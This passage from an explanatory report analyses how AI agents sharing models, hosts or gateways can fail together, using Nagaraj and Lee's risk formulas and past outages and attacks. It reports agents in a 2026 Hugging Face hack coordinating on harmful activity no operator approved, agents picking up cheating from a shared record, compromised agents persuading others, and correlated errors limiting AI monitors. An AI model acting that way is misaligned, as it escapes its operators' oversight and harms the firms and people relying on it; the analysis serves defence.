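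At least one large failure of this general kind has happened in practice. In the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, hundreds of agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few refused. Tieman and Markou cite it as a warning that near-identical agents can fail together. The coordination suggests that the behavior spread from agent to agent, but copies of one model might also have behaved alike without influencing each other.

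### Hosts, gateways and hidden dependence

Products that share a host can fail together even if their models have nothing in common. If ten products run in one data centre with no backup elsewhere, a power fault or a successful attack there stops all ten. This risk can be inferred from how the products are built, and incidents such as the AI outage of 3 September 2026 provide real-world evidence of it.

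The concentration of the whole supply chain is harder to judge. Krishnan and colleagues give no market shares for the few models they see as leading. Shares in one layer can also hide dependence in another. Suppose three models serve 40, 30 and 30 per cent of a country's hospitals. A fault in the largest model would affect 40 per cent of hospitals, but if the two smaller ones run in the same data centre, a fault there would affect 60 per cent. A survey that asked hospitals only which model they used would not reveal the shared data centre.

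Chen's experiment reached models from 21 providers through OpenRouter, a gateway that sells access to many companies' models through a single account. *Heads of Security* used the same service for most of its tests of transfer. A firm that connected to its models only through such a gateway could switch between dozens of them when one failed, but would lose access to all of them if the gateway went down.

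Organisations that use the same software may not share all its faults. The LiteLLM attack, for example, did not affect systems that were set to use an earlier version. Customers have less of this kind of protection when a supplier runs the software, because the supplier can change it for all of them at once.

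## Can variety and separation prevent a shared failure?

Suppose a bank uses two AI checkers, and each misses 5 per cent of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.25 per cent of faults (0.05 × 0.05). If the second misses 60 per cent of the faults that the first missed, both miss 3 per cent (0.05 × 0.6). The second checker is still useful, but a bank that assumed independence would expect only a twelfth as many faults to get through as actually do.

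In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) study the same problem in large groups of agents. They examine which defences still work when many agents depend on one foundation model. Both are economists at the US Federal Reserve, but the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views.

### A floor that more agents cannot lower

In Nagaraj and Lee's model, each agent does some ordinary harm through its own mistakes, and occasionally a common shock, such as a bad update, also hits every agent at once. They measure the risk by expected shortfall, which is the average harm in the worst cases (at a level of 95 per cent, the worst 5 per cent). An average over all cases would make a rare disaster look small, because most cases involve little harm.

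As the number of agents grows, the expected shortfall per agent approaches

*M* *p* / (1 − *t*) + *m*

where *M* is the harm that the shock does to each agent, *p* is the chance of a shock in any one period, *t* is the level that marks off the worst cases, and *m* is the average ordinary harm. The formula applies when *p* is no larger than 1 − *t*, so that all the shocks fit among the worst cases.

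Let *M* be 100, *p* 1 per cent, *t* 95 per cent and *m* 1. The result is

100 × 0.01 / 0.05 + 1 = 21

The worst 5 per cent of 1,000 periods is 50 periods. Ten of them have a shock and a harm of 101 per agent, and the other 40 have a harm of about 1 per agent. That makes about 1,050 in total, or an average of 21 per period. The expected loss, averaged over all 1,000 periods, is only 2.

The number of agents doesn't appear in the formula, so adding agents can't bring the figure below 21. Without the common shock, it would fall to 1 because the agents' separate mistakes would average out. In a simulation with made-up figures, Nagaraj and Lee found that a single agent needed $2,245 of cover against losses at the 99 per cent level. With 256 agents, the cover needed per agent fell to $153 if the agents were independent, but only to $782 if they shared a model.

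AI monitors have the same limitation. If the errors of *N* monitors have correlation *r*, averaging their readings leaves a share (1 − *r*)/*N* + *r* of a single monitor's error variance, a measure of how widely its errors spread. With a correlation of 0.3, ten monitors leave 37 per cent of the variance, and adding another 990 only reduces this to 30 per cent.

### What a second model changes

Suppose half the agents move to a second model, whose shocks are just as likely but independent of the first model's. Each shock hits half as many agents, but shocks come about twice as often. The expected shortfall at the 95 per cent level is still 21. With ten independent models, it falls to about 12.

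The chance that every agent fails together changes much more, from 1 in 100 with one model to 1 in 10,000 with two. If harm adds up agent by agent, a second model brings little benefit. If a service breaks down only when most of its agents fail, as when a region runs out of hospital beds, a second model could prevent the breakdown, but only if the surviving half has enough spare capacity to take over the work.

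The 1 in 10,000 figure also assumes that the two models fail independently, which is doubtful because real models make correlated errors. If 60 per cent of the shocks that hit the first model also hit the second, just as the second checker missed 60 per cent of what the first one missed, both would fail in 0.6 per cent of periods, or 60 in 10,000. So an organisation that pays for a second model should find out whether it shares training data, a host or a gateway with the first.

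A supplier can get some of the benefit of variety with a single model by releasing updates in stages. If it tries each update on 5 per cent of agents and always catches a fault there, only those agents suffer the shock, and the expected shortfall in the example drops from 21 to 2. Staged release works for faults that appear quickly, but it doesn't help against a hidden backdoor, and it delays urgent repairs.

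### Sealed segments and the contagion threshold

Variety and staged updates reduce the damage from a common shock, but the damage from contagion, in which a fault spreads from agent to agent, has to be calculated differently. Let *b* be the average number of other agents that each compromised agent would pass the fault to. If each agent is linked to three others and passes the fault along half of those links, *b* is 1.5.

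When *b* is below 1, outbreaks die out. When *b* is above 1, an outbreak can reach a large share of all agents. That share, *S*, satisfies

*S* = 1 − exp(−*bS*)

where exp(−*x*) means *e*, about 2.718, to the power −*x*. The equation comes from asking how an agent escapes. If a share *S* of agents is compromised, an average of *bS* links would bring the fault to any given agent. The chance that no link does so is exp(−*bS*), and the agents that don't escape make up the share *S*.

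At *b* = 1.5, *S* is 58 per cent. If the agents ran on more varied software, so that a fault crossed only 30 per cent of links, *b* would fall to 0.9. An average outbreak would then affect about ten agents, even in a population of a million.

Segmentation limits an outbreak even if *b* stays at 1.5. If the agents are split into ten equal segments with no links between them, an outbreak that starts in one segment can reach 58 per cent of that segment, or 5.8 per cent of all agents. An attacker who enters three segments can reach about 17 per cent of all agents, and one who enters all ten can reach 58 per cent. Nagaraj and Lee therefore argue that segments need separate credentials and separate suppliers. If the segments share a password, an attacker who steals it can enter all ten.

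When agents can message each other, a fault has a second way to spread, because a compromised agent can persuade another to take a harmful action without breaking into it. Suppose each compromised agent passes the fault to an average of 0.8 others through technical links and 0.4 through messages. Then *b* is 1.2, and an outbreak can reach 31 per cent of agents. A security team that checked only the technical links would put *b* at 0.8, safely below 1.

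Adding the two numbers is right only if an agent fooled by a message then spreads the fault by both routes. If it can only pass on the message, the outcome depends on the larger number, and 0.8 is still safe. Either way, a company that blocks network traffic between two departments but lets their agents read the same shared documents has left a route open. In Vaid's experiments, agents picked up cheating from a shared record without any break-in.

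### An attacker who picks the target and the moment

In the formulas so far, the shock is an accident. Someone who causes it on purpose decides where and when it starts and how hard to try.

At *b* = 1.5, a fault that starts at a random agent has a 58 per cent chance of causing a large outbreak and otherwise dies out. An attacker who knows the network can choose a starting point that is certain to cause one. A network just below the threshold is also vulnerable, because an attacker can raise *b* from 0.9 to 1 by making the fault 11 per cent more likely to cross each link. The attacker can also wait for a market panic or a night of emergencies, when the agents are busiest and the people who check them have the least time.

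A widely used model also attracts attacks. Freedom to Tinker (2004), a blog on technology policy, described a "monoculture penalty" for popular software. Attackers prefer a common product, and an infection spreads faster when most of the computers it tries are running that product. Nagaraj and Lee argue that the harm from an attack on a shared model grows with the number of agents that use it, while the cost of the attack stays about the same, so above some number of agents the shared model becomes a better target than any single firm.

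In the paper's example, a criminal who wants money and fears arrest prefers to attack the shared model once about 36 agents use it. An attacker who mainly wants to cause damage, as a hostile state might, prefers to do so once about five agents use it. Stronger defences at the supplier raise both numbers. A spy may still prefer a few quiet intrusions, so the argument applies best to sabotage.

This makes growth a risk. When accidents were the only cause, adding agents left the expected shortfall at 21. If having more users makes the model a more tempting target and the chance of a shock rises from 1 to 2 per cent, the expected shortfall rises to 41.

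It also makes past incidents a poor guide. Most recorded attacks come from criminals, who usually have good reasons to avoid the best-defended target and the police attention that would follow. An attacker who wants to bring down a whole sector may leave no record until it succeeds. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that stress tests should start from an imagined successful attack, because estimates based on past losses won't include one.

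### Why each firm spends too little on prevention

Suppose a bank can spend $3 million a year to keep its agents away from irreversible payments. This would save the bank $2 million in expected losses and the firms connected to it another $4 million. The spending is worthwhile for the group, but the bank itself would lose $1 million. If every firm declines to spend for this reason, all of them are less safe than they would choose to be if they decided together.

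Nagaraj and Lee prove a general version of this. Each firm considers the contagion that could come back to it but ignores what it could pass to others, so the firms with the most routes to others fall furthest short on prevention. In a simulated network of 200 firms, requiring every firm to meet the level of prevention that was best for the group cut expected harm by 39.1 per cent.

Meetings and voluntary pledges would not close this gap in the model, because each firm's cheapest choice is the same whatever its neighbours do. That result depends on how the model adds up the harm. In practice, a firm might invest more after its neighbours do, for example because its customers begin to expect it. But polluters have the same basic incentive, and there is little reason to expect AI suppliers or their customers to be free of it.

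### Is prevention the only thing that works?

Nagaraj and Lee chose all their figures for illustration, and none comes from a real deployment or market. The most important figure, the chance of a common shock, is also the hardest to estimate, because the whole record may contain one such event or none. In the worked example, raising that chance from 0.2 per cent to 5 per cent raises the expected shortfall from 5 to 101. The formulas can show whether a defence raises or lowers the risk, but a bank can't yet use them to decide how much to spend.

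The paper's boldest claim is that only prevention, or cutting the shared dependence, can reduce irreversible harm from a common shock, and that detection, backups and extra agents don't help. The proof assumes that review can't stop an irreversible act. That is true when the review comes after a database with no backup has been deleted, or after a payment that nobody can recall.

Reviewing acts before they happen can work, and Nagaraj and Lee accept that their result weakens if it does. In one of their examples, the average catastrophic loss in the worst 1 per cent of cases is about $148,000, while the limit is $2,500. To meet that limit, review would have to block more than 98 per cent of the catastrophic acts, which is a very high standard but a possible one.

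The claim also depends partly on how prevention is defined. In the hospital example, a rule that a person must sign off high-risk decisions counts as prevention, but many security teams would call it review. If every check before the act counts as prevention, then almost by definition nothing else can stop an irreversible act. It is still good advice to put the check before the payment leaves, or not to give the agent the power to send it.

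Nagaraj and Lee go further, arguing that detection can increase the most serious harm. If defenders watch one route closely, an attacker with a fixed amount of effort will shift it to a route they can't see. In their example, heavy spending on detection raises the attacker's share of effort on the hidden route from 14 per cent to almost 100 per cent, and the harm done through it from 0.15 to 0.40. By their formulas, however, total harm through both routes falls from about 1.08 to 0.40. Spending on detection is therefore a bad investment only if harm through the hidden route is much more serious than harm through the other, as it may be when it is irreversible. Real attackers may also give up when an attack becomes harder, which the example doesn't allow for.

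### Different models that copy one another

Even if every agent ran on a different model and no shock was shared, the agents could still fail together by imitating one another. Suppose each agent would do a harm of 1 on its own but adds a fraction λ of the average harm its peers are doing. If one trading agent sells too fast, for instance, the others speed up too. The average harm then settles at

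1 / (1 − λ)

If agents copy a tenth of their peers' behaviour in calm periods and six-tenths under stress, average harm is 1.11 in calm periods and 2.5 under stress. With stress in 3 per cent of periods, average harm in the worst 5 per cent of periods (the expected shortfall at the 95 per cent level) is 1.94, against 1.15 across all periods. Both figures are the same for any number of agents. Using more kinds of model does not narrow this gap, because the agents already have no model in common.

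This would happen only if agents copied more under stress, which Nagaraj and Lee call a conjecture. They cite an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025) that repeated a classic herding study, using language models in place of financial professionals. The models followed their private information 61 to 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for the people. This suggests that agents may copy less than human traders. But when the researchers told the models to maximise profit, they began to follow the crowd in some cases when that was profitable. Companies that deploy trading agents will presumably give them the same instruction. Nobody has tested whether agents copy more when time is short or information is poor.

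If AI agents follow one another, one remedy is to divide them into groups that can't see each other's actions. In theory, this works well when the groups face separate conditions. It would help least in a market-wide panic, when it is most needed, because the panic reaches every group at once. Designers could instead limit how much weight an agent gives to its peers and make sure the limit doesn't loosen under pressure.

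### The argument over software diversity

Security specialists were arguing about variety long before anyone sold AI agents. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) distinguishes redundancy, which means having spare copies of a system, from diversification, which means having systems of different kinds. Spare copies protect against random faults, such as a broken disk, but are no use if one attack can reach every copy. At the time, Windows accounted for 94 per cent of the consumer operating-system software sold in the United States. Worms such as Nimda and Slammer spread quickly because the next computer they reached was likely to run the same software.

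Geer and colleagues wanted governments to "break the monoculture". Their publisher was a trade association that had warned about Microsoft's dominance during antitrust proceedings, though it said they had reached their conclusions independently. In *A Rubicon*, Geer argues that redundancy adds to the risk from a deliberate attacker, because each spare copy repeats the same weakness.

In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, Birman and Schneider (2009) replied that the usual view of monoculture "oversimplifies and misleads". They had earlier run a workshop for the US Air Force, which planned to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. The workshop's report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), advised the Air Force to go ahead.

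The main reason to give every computer the same configuration is that attackers often exploit mistakes in how people set up a system, and experts can set up one configuration with great care. If an organisation has 20 different configurations, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of a serious mistake, the chance that at least one has a mistake is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. With a single configuration it is 5 per cent, and probably less if the experts spend all their time on it. If one weak computer lets an attacker reach the others, the organisation with 20 configurations is much easier to break into. However, a mistake in a single shared configuration affects every computer.

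Schneider accepts that uniformity makes flaws in the software itself more dangerous. The proposed remedy was automated diversity, in which a tool randomly changes each copy of a program without changing what the program does. Windows Vista, for example, could move parts of the operating system to unpredictable places in memory, so an attack written for one computer would often crash another instead of taking it over. This protection works only some of the time, and a crash is still a failure if the computer runs something urgent.

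Bruce Schneier, who had signed the 2003 report, also came to doubt its argument. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) objected that variety takes more money and expertise, and that one operating system locked down by experts is safer than two run by people who know less. He noted that hundreds of varieties protect crops, while a company might manage two operating systems, and "two is little better than one". A mixed network is also open to attacks on either system. Geer himself granted in the programming magazine ACM Queue that making computers all alike or all different each has advantages.

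A shared model is faster to repair, because its maker can fix a flaw for every user at once. If a country's hospitals use ten models instead, all ten makers must check whether their models have the flaw, and the slowest may take months, during which an attacker who knows about the flaw can exploit it. But if the hospitals all used one model, a bad repair would also reach all of them at once, unless the maker released it in stages.

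Automated diversity may be hard to apply to language models. Rearranging a program's memory doesn't change how a model interprets a sentence, so it would not stop a prompt injection. Nagaraj and Lee suspect that even switching to a different model would help less against a deceptive message than against an ordinary software exploit. An exploit depends on the details of one program, whereas a plausible request for a payment might work on many models.

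The documented thefts of AI keys support the case for uniformity, since many of the thieves exploited keys left in published code or agents with too much access. A standard set-up, with narrow permissions and keys stored out of reach, would prevent much of this at small firms without security experts. But as Schneider warns, a state is unlikely to use subtle attacks while obvious ones work, so "today's attacks are not a good predictor for tomorrow's". If better set-ups block the obvious attacks, states will have more reason to look for flaws in the models themselves, and relying on a single model does the most harm against attacks of that kind. A sector could follow both sides' advice by standardising how its members set up and restrict agents while keeping at least two separately hosted models in use, each with enough capacity to take over essential work.

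## What do past outages and attacks show?

Nagaraj and Lee had to invent the figures in their formulas, partly because AI systems have seldom failed together on a large scale. Other software has often failed this way. Those failures show how widely a problem in one shared component can spread and how long repairs take, though most were accidents, in which nobody chose the target or tried to obstruct repairs.

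### NotPetya, CrowdStrike and Amazon

On 27 June 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, malware that posed as ransomware but gave victims no way to recover their files. The hackers had broken into the maker of M.E.Doc, a program that many Ukrainian firms used to file taxes, and sent the malware to its customers as an update. It then spread by itself, using stolen passwords and a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed three months earlier. The passwords let it into computers that had the fix. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged in 2018 that the Russian military was "almost certainly" responsible, and American prosecutors charged six Russian officers in 2020.

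The shared tax program delivered the NotPetya malware to many firms at once, which was a common shock, and the malware's spread through their networks was contagion. Ukraine was the target, but foreign companies with offices there were infected too. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers. NotPetya also hit Rosneft, Russia's state-controlled oil company, which suggests that the attackers couldn't control where it went.

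On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software accidentally crashed about 8.5 million computers. The software runs in the core of Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer, and the update made it check a 21st item of data when it had only 20. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines crashed again whenever they started, so they couldn't download the correction. The company had sent the update to all its customers at once. A staged release would probably have caught the fault, because the crashes began immediately.

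Amazon's cloud failure of 20 October 2025 began with a blank entry in an address list. Two automated programs were updating the address of a database service in northern Virginia. One ran late and replaced the new entry with an old one, which the other then deleted as out of date. Software that looked up the address found nothing. Other Amazon services that relied on the database also failed, and the outage disrupted apps, banks and Perplexity's AI search.

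The cost estimates for these failures are rough and cover different losses. White House officials estimated NotPetya's total damage. For CrowdStrike, the insurer Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. For Amazon, the risk-modelling firm CyberCube estimated only what insurers might pay.

| Failure | Reach | Recovery | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
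| NotPetya | Over 60 countries | About ten days for Maersk to reinstall its systems | Over $10 billion |
| CrowdStrike | Under 1 per cent of Windows computers | About ten days until 99 per cent were back | $5.4 billion |
| Amazon | About 17 million user reports | Under three hours for the database, over 14 for everything | $38 million to $581 million |

CrowdStrike's customers took days to recover because staff had to repair many of the computers by hand, whereas Amazon could fix the problem for everyone by correcting one record. A faulty update to a hosted AI model would be more like Amazon's failure, since the host could restore the old version for all its customers. But if AI agents had already deleted records or sent payments, each customer would have to repair the damage separately.

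### Three AI services in one morning

On 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all failed within about an hour and a half. Anthropic reported errors from 13:23 UTC and xAI, the maker of Grok, from 13:30. OpenAI's problems began shortly before 15:00, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. Users also complained about Google's Gemini, but Google confirmed no incident.

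Anthropic blamed an "infrastructure issue" without naming an outside supplier. When CircleID published its report that day, the providers had identified no common cause, and Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and Cloudflare had reported no major incidents. A hidden shared dependency and coincidence were both still possible.

Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three services to go down at once. A rough calculation gives an idea of how unusual. An independent monitor counted 20 incidents at OpenAI in 90 days, as Mawson (2026) reported in *Friday the 13th delivers tech horror show*. Suppose that each of the three companies has incidents at that rate, at random and independently. The number of times a year that all three would start having trouble within the same two hours is about

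3 × 2² × (20 / 2,160)³ × 8,760 ≈ 0.08

There are 2,160 hours in 90 days and 8,760 in a year, and 3 × 2² accounts for the ways three starting times can fit into two hours. This gives an average of about one such coincidence every 12 years. But services are more likely to fail when they are busy and when engineers are changing them. If all the incidents fell within the same 12 hours of the day, coincidences would average about one every three years. Many of the 20 incidents were probably small, so three serious failures would coincide less often. Even so, the timing alone is weak evidence of a common cause.

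A third possibility is that people who lost Claude or Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The order of the failures fits, but nobody has published evidence that this happened. Such an overload would matter to any firm that keeps a second model as a backup, because many other firms may turn to the same one. According to CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026), the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes says that AI services can't add computing power as quickly as ordinary web services because they need scarce, specialised hardware.

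### A day without email

On Thursday 12 November 2026, most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, lost access to their mailboxes. The disruption lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes. *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (Redmond, 2026) ranks it among the biggest in the history of Microsoft 365, the company's package of office services. Microsoft declared the incident over early on Saturday (365Fanatic, *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*).

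In its final review, Microsoft (2026) traced the outage to a hidden defect in the gateway servers that Exchange Online uses. The defect made servers freeze under heavy load. The load was heavy because maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the same gateways, and North American offices were at their busiest. These ordinary conditions would have caused no disruption without the defect.

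Microsoft introduced the defect in July, when it began installing a fix for the gateway software, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Traces Outlook Outage to Gateway Fix and Teams Routing Shift* (2026). The company saw no ill effects for more than three months. Its tests had missed the defect because they didn't reproduce the mix of customer traffic and hardware that exposed it.

The shared defect was a common shock. Rerouting then made the outage worse through contagion, because when a server froze, the system sent its traffic to the others. Nearly 14 per cent of capacity was missing before the outage began, so each remaining server already had to carry about 16 per cent more than usual (1 / 0.86 ≈ 1.16). At the worst point, more than four in five servers were unresponsive. If the others had received all the traffic, each would have had over five times its normal load.

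Microsoft could move Teams and several other services to different gateways, but it couldn't move Exchange Online at scale. Engineers eventually restored the earlier software and restarted the servers in groups.

The outage also affected AI products whose models were working. Claude's mail, calendar and search tools for Microsoft 365 failed on most requests, and ChatGPT's Microsoft connectors also had problems, as Mawson reported. A company that kept both models in case one failed would still have had no assistant that could reliably read its email.

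### A router in Arkansas

The next day, communications became unstable at 17 of the 22 American centres that guide aircraft between airports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the country from about 3:30 pm until 8:15 pm Eastern time, the longest such halt since the attacks of September 2001. Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights, though the FAA cautions that the halt did not directly cause every cancellation. These figures come from *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026).

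The FAA traced the trouble to radar equipment in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where its contractor L3Harris had been installing a new router. The network received only about 200 to 250 connection attempts a second, but that was enough to destabilise the agency's old equipment. The network recovered once L3Harris blocked both sites.

Those involved still disagree about who was at fault. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent switch from copper wire to fibre. Juniper, which made the new device, says it worked as the installer had configured it. The FAA's chief, Bryan Bedford, told Congress on 1 December that a "bad installation" was the cause, according to ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026). Inquisitr's *FAA chief Bryan Bedford says botched router install caused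 nationwide ground stop* (2026) reports that the fibre line was also flawed.

A day later the Transportation Secretary, Sean Duffy, blamed L3Harris for a wrong configuration and poor monitoring, and admitted that the FAA should have supervised it better. His department then asked its inspector general to investigate the contractor, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026). None of these accounts involves an attack or an urgent software patch. A smaller failure in 2009 delayed 820 flights after a technician at L3Harris's predecessor misconfigured a router.

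### Banks, an airline and the NSA

Backus (2026) reported in *Tech outages are “gentle” compared to what could come* that on Monday 16 November customers of Chase, JPMorgan's retail bank, had trouble using its services and technical problems at United Airlines disrupted flights. Other banks had trouble too. On Tuesday the classified internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, went down. In *The NSA’s Internal Computer System for Sharing Highly Classified Information*, Tangermann (2026) cited CNN's sources as saying there was no evidence of a cyberattack.

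JPMorgan blamed software bugs. The NSA said that "scheduled routine maintenance" had caused a "temporary degradation" of some networks (McAfee, 2026, *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington*). Neither explanation is detailed enough for an outsider to check. By contrast, Microsoft published a full review, and the aviation officials testified under questioning.

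The failures may look more clustered than they were because the first two drew attention. By Tuesday journalists were also reporting complaints about Gmail, Apple Pay and the Marriott hotel chain, which might have gone unnoticed in another week. Microsoft's incident register listed separate disruptions going back to 6 October.

### Did hurried patches cause the outages?

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told Congress on 18 November that the incidents were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes". He said they were not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack. The day before, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin had told reporters that it was 98 per cent certain that no cyberattack was involved (Tangermann, 2026, *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*).

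Citing three anonymous sources, the Washington Sun reported that Wall Street executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that attempts to fix flaws found by AI had caused the outages. A congressional official told the outlet that organisations were installing more patches at once than their systems were designed to handle.

Both accounts could be true, because an urgent patch is a technical change. Pressure to patch could cause separate outages at several organisations without anyone planning them. Clayton's testimony rules out a coordinated attack, but not this kind of shared pressure.

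The patching explanation fits some of the failures much better than others, and it has the strongest support at the banks. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said real-time AI security patching was behind recent banking glitches (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). A bank has some reason to prefer this explanation, since it makes an outage look like a side effect of diligent security work. Still, Moynihan's bank had assigned 3,000 employees and 1,000 contractors to fixing flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos and other advanced models (PYMNTS, 2026, *Bank of America Deploys 4,000 Workers to Patch Vulnerabilities*), and had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the work (Colliander, 2026, *Bank of America tog in 1 000 konsulter för att täppa till AI-hålen*). His statement doesn't settle whether the "software bugs" at JPMorgan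 came from a security patch.

The ground stop is the clearest counterexample, because the trouble started during the installation of a new router. Microsoft's outage did involve a software fix, but EconoTimes does not describe it as a security patch. The company had begun installing the fix in July, and it ran for three months without trouble, which does not fit the picture of systems overwhelmed by too many patches at once. The NSA's word "scheduled" suggests the work was not rushed, although scheduled maintenance can include urgent patches.

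Crosscheck, a little-known fact-checking site, rated two claims from the Washington Sun's report unproven and a third misleading (*Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?*, 2026). Its ratings came six days before Moynihan's remarks, which strengthened the case for the banks. Forlini (2026) made a narrower claim than the Washington Sun's sources, reporting in *'A failure of implementation'* that some patches for flaws found by AI had caused failures. The public evidence supports that claim, but not the claim that hurried patches explain all of that week's outages.

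### More flaws and less time to fix them

AI can cause outages even when it is used to improve security. AI tools find more flaws, so organisations have more patches to install. Attackers have these tools too, so delaying a patch becomes riskier and organisations spend less time on testing. A patch that conflicts with old software may then reach customers before anyone notices the problem.

The effects of more patches and shorter tests multiply. Suppose a bank installs 500 patches a month and one in 1,000 causes an outage. It can expect an outage every two months. If the number of patches triples and shorter tests double the chance that each patch causes an outage, the bank can expect three outages a month (1,500 × 0.002), six times as many as before.

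The tripling in this example matches one public estimate. Nicole Perlroth, a former cybersecurity reporter for the New York Times, wrote on 17 November that AI had tripled the pace of software flaw discovery from the previous year, as McAfee reported. The number of patches at any one bank may not grow at the same rate, because it depends on which software the bank runs.

Some patches are more urgent than others, because attackers exploit only some flaws. Suppose they exploit 1 in 100 of the flaws that the bank's 1,500 monthly patches fix. If the bank knew which 15 they were, it could install those patches at once and test the other 1,485 at its usual pace. It can't know for certain, but it can first patch flaws already under attack and flaws in systems that anyone on the internet can reach.

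If the number of flaws triples and attackers keep exploiting the same small share, the number they exploit triples too. AI may also raise that share by making more flaws worth exploiting.

Perlroth argued that organisations are under "enormous pressure" to patch and update software faster, which makes the fixes more likely to break things in unexpected ways. Perlroth also wrote that, according to McAfee, the average time to exploit a flaw had fallen to minus seven days, meaning that exploitation typically starts before a patch is available. This average covers only flaws that attackers do exploit. The figure still weakens the case for relying on faster patching alone, because no patch can stop an attack that comes before it. Segmentation and limits on what each system may do can help until a patch is available.

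### From accidents to attacks

Backus reported that Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon official, called the November outages a "gentle" warning and argued that adversaries would try to do on purpose what a contractor had done by accident. Goldstein is right about how far such an attack could reach, because an attacker who controlled a router or gateway could presumably bring down anything that an accidental fault in it could. The ground stop also revealed publicly that trouble at two remote sites could halt departures across the United States.

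That control is hard to get. Microsoft's outage required a defect that the company's own tests had missed and three conditions that outsiders would have struggled to arrange or even observe. A state that wanted the same result would probably look for an easier method, such as the compromised software update that spread NotPetya. The details of an accident are therefore a poor guide to how an attacker would proceed.

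Accidents are also little help in predicting how often attacks will happen, because that depends on what governments want. CRN reports that Splunk, which sells monitoring software, attributes about 30 per cent of downtime at large companies to security incidents. That figure includes ordinary crime, and it could become useless as a forecast if even one government at war decided to attack.

Recovery times from accidental outages are likely to understate how long recovery from an attack would take. Microsoft could go back to an earlier version of its software because nobody had destroyed it. CrowdStrike's customers usually still had their files, while victims of the NotPetya attack often lost theirs. An attacker can also damage backups before starting the visible part of the attack, or wait for the repair and strike again.

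In March 2026, during the conflict with Iran, a nearby strike took Amazon's Bahrain data-centre region offline, and another strike directly hit its region in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again on 23 March. CRN cites reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard attacked the Bahrain site. Amazon advised customers in the Gulf to back up their data or move to another region because it could not promise that the attacks were over. In May, overheating knocked out services at an Amazon data centre in Virginia, and the company restored power within hours.

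## How exposed are utilities, transport and banks?

A failure at a waterworks or a bank can do more harm than an email outage, and AI exposes such organisations in two ways. Attackers can use AI against them even if they use none themselves, which is the only exposure for a small town with an old pump controller and no AI. A fault in a model or at its supplier can also disrupt service at organisations that depend on AI, without any attack. This is the main exposure for a well-defended bank that checks every payment with one company's model.

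### Controllers and the water attacks of July 2026

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a small, rugged computer that controls a machine. Many times a second, it reads sensors, follows a stored program and switches equipment on or off. At a water tower, the program might start a pump when the tank falls to 40 per cent full and stop it at 90 per cent. Staff watch the readings on a screen in a control room. Anyone who can change the program could make the tank overflow or run dry, and might also be able to change what the screen shows.

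In July 2026 hackers targeted more than 100 American water systems with internet-accessible equipment, according to figures from CISA, the US cyber-defence agency (Abdullahi 2026, *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month*). More than 30 of them were in Minnesota, where the attacks took place over two days. The town of Braham lost its computerised controls, which shut down its well and treatment plant until staff restored them. Other Minnesota towns kept their water running by hand, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity*. Cybersecurity Dive reported that a utility in Georgia told customers to boil their water and restored service within a few hours, while two in New Jersey switched to manual operation without losing service. Elsewhere, some operators briefly suspended supply or dealt with sewage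 floods.

Officials suspect that hackers linked to Iran carried out the cyberattacks on New Jersey water utilities. Sources told ABC News that the attackers had exploited a flaw in widely used utility software, which would make the attacks a common shock. Nobody appeared to have fallen ill, and there was no widespread loss of water, according to 6abc's *NJ water utilities hit by cyberattacks with suspected link to Iran* (2026).

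### AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers

The evidence that attackers use AI against controllers comes mainly from a warning that American agencies issued on 19 August. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), by the NSA, CISA, the FBI, the energy department and the Environmental Protection Agency, describes attackers who search for Siemens S7 controllers reachable from the internet. They use AI and public information about known weaknesses to write scripts that can read and change a controller's data while posing as ordinary monitoring software.

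The agencies judge that the activity is "likely" reconnaissance by attackers who are developing their methods and preparing to disrupt critical infrastructure later. The most targeted sectors include energy, water, chemicals, food and manufacturing. Greig (2026) notes in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* that the agencies do not identify the attackers, and SecurityWeek reports that they mention no high-impact attack. The warning is good evidence that attackers use AI to prepare for attacks, but it doesn't show that AI has helped anyone damage a plant.

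The agencies also say that AI dramatically reduces the time and expertise needed to write such scripts, though they don't measure the reduction. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reports a similar account from experts, who say that attackers once had to buy a controller or study its manuals before targeting it, and that AI now shortens that work. Attackers still usually get in through an exposed device with a weak password or an old flaw.

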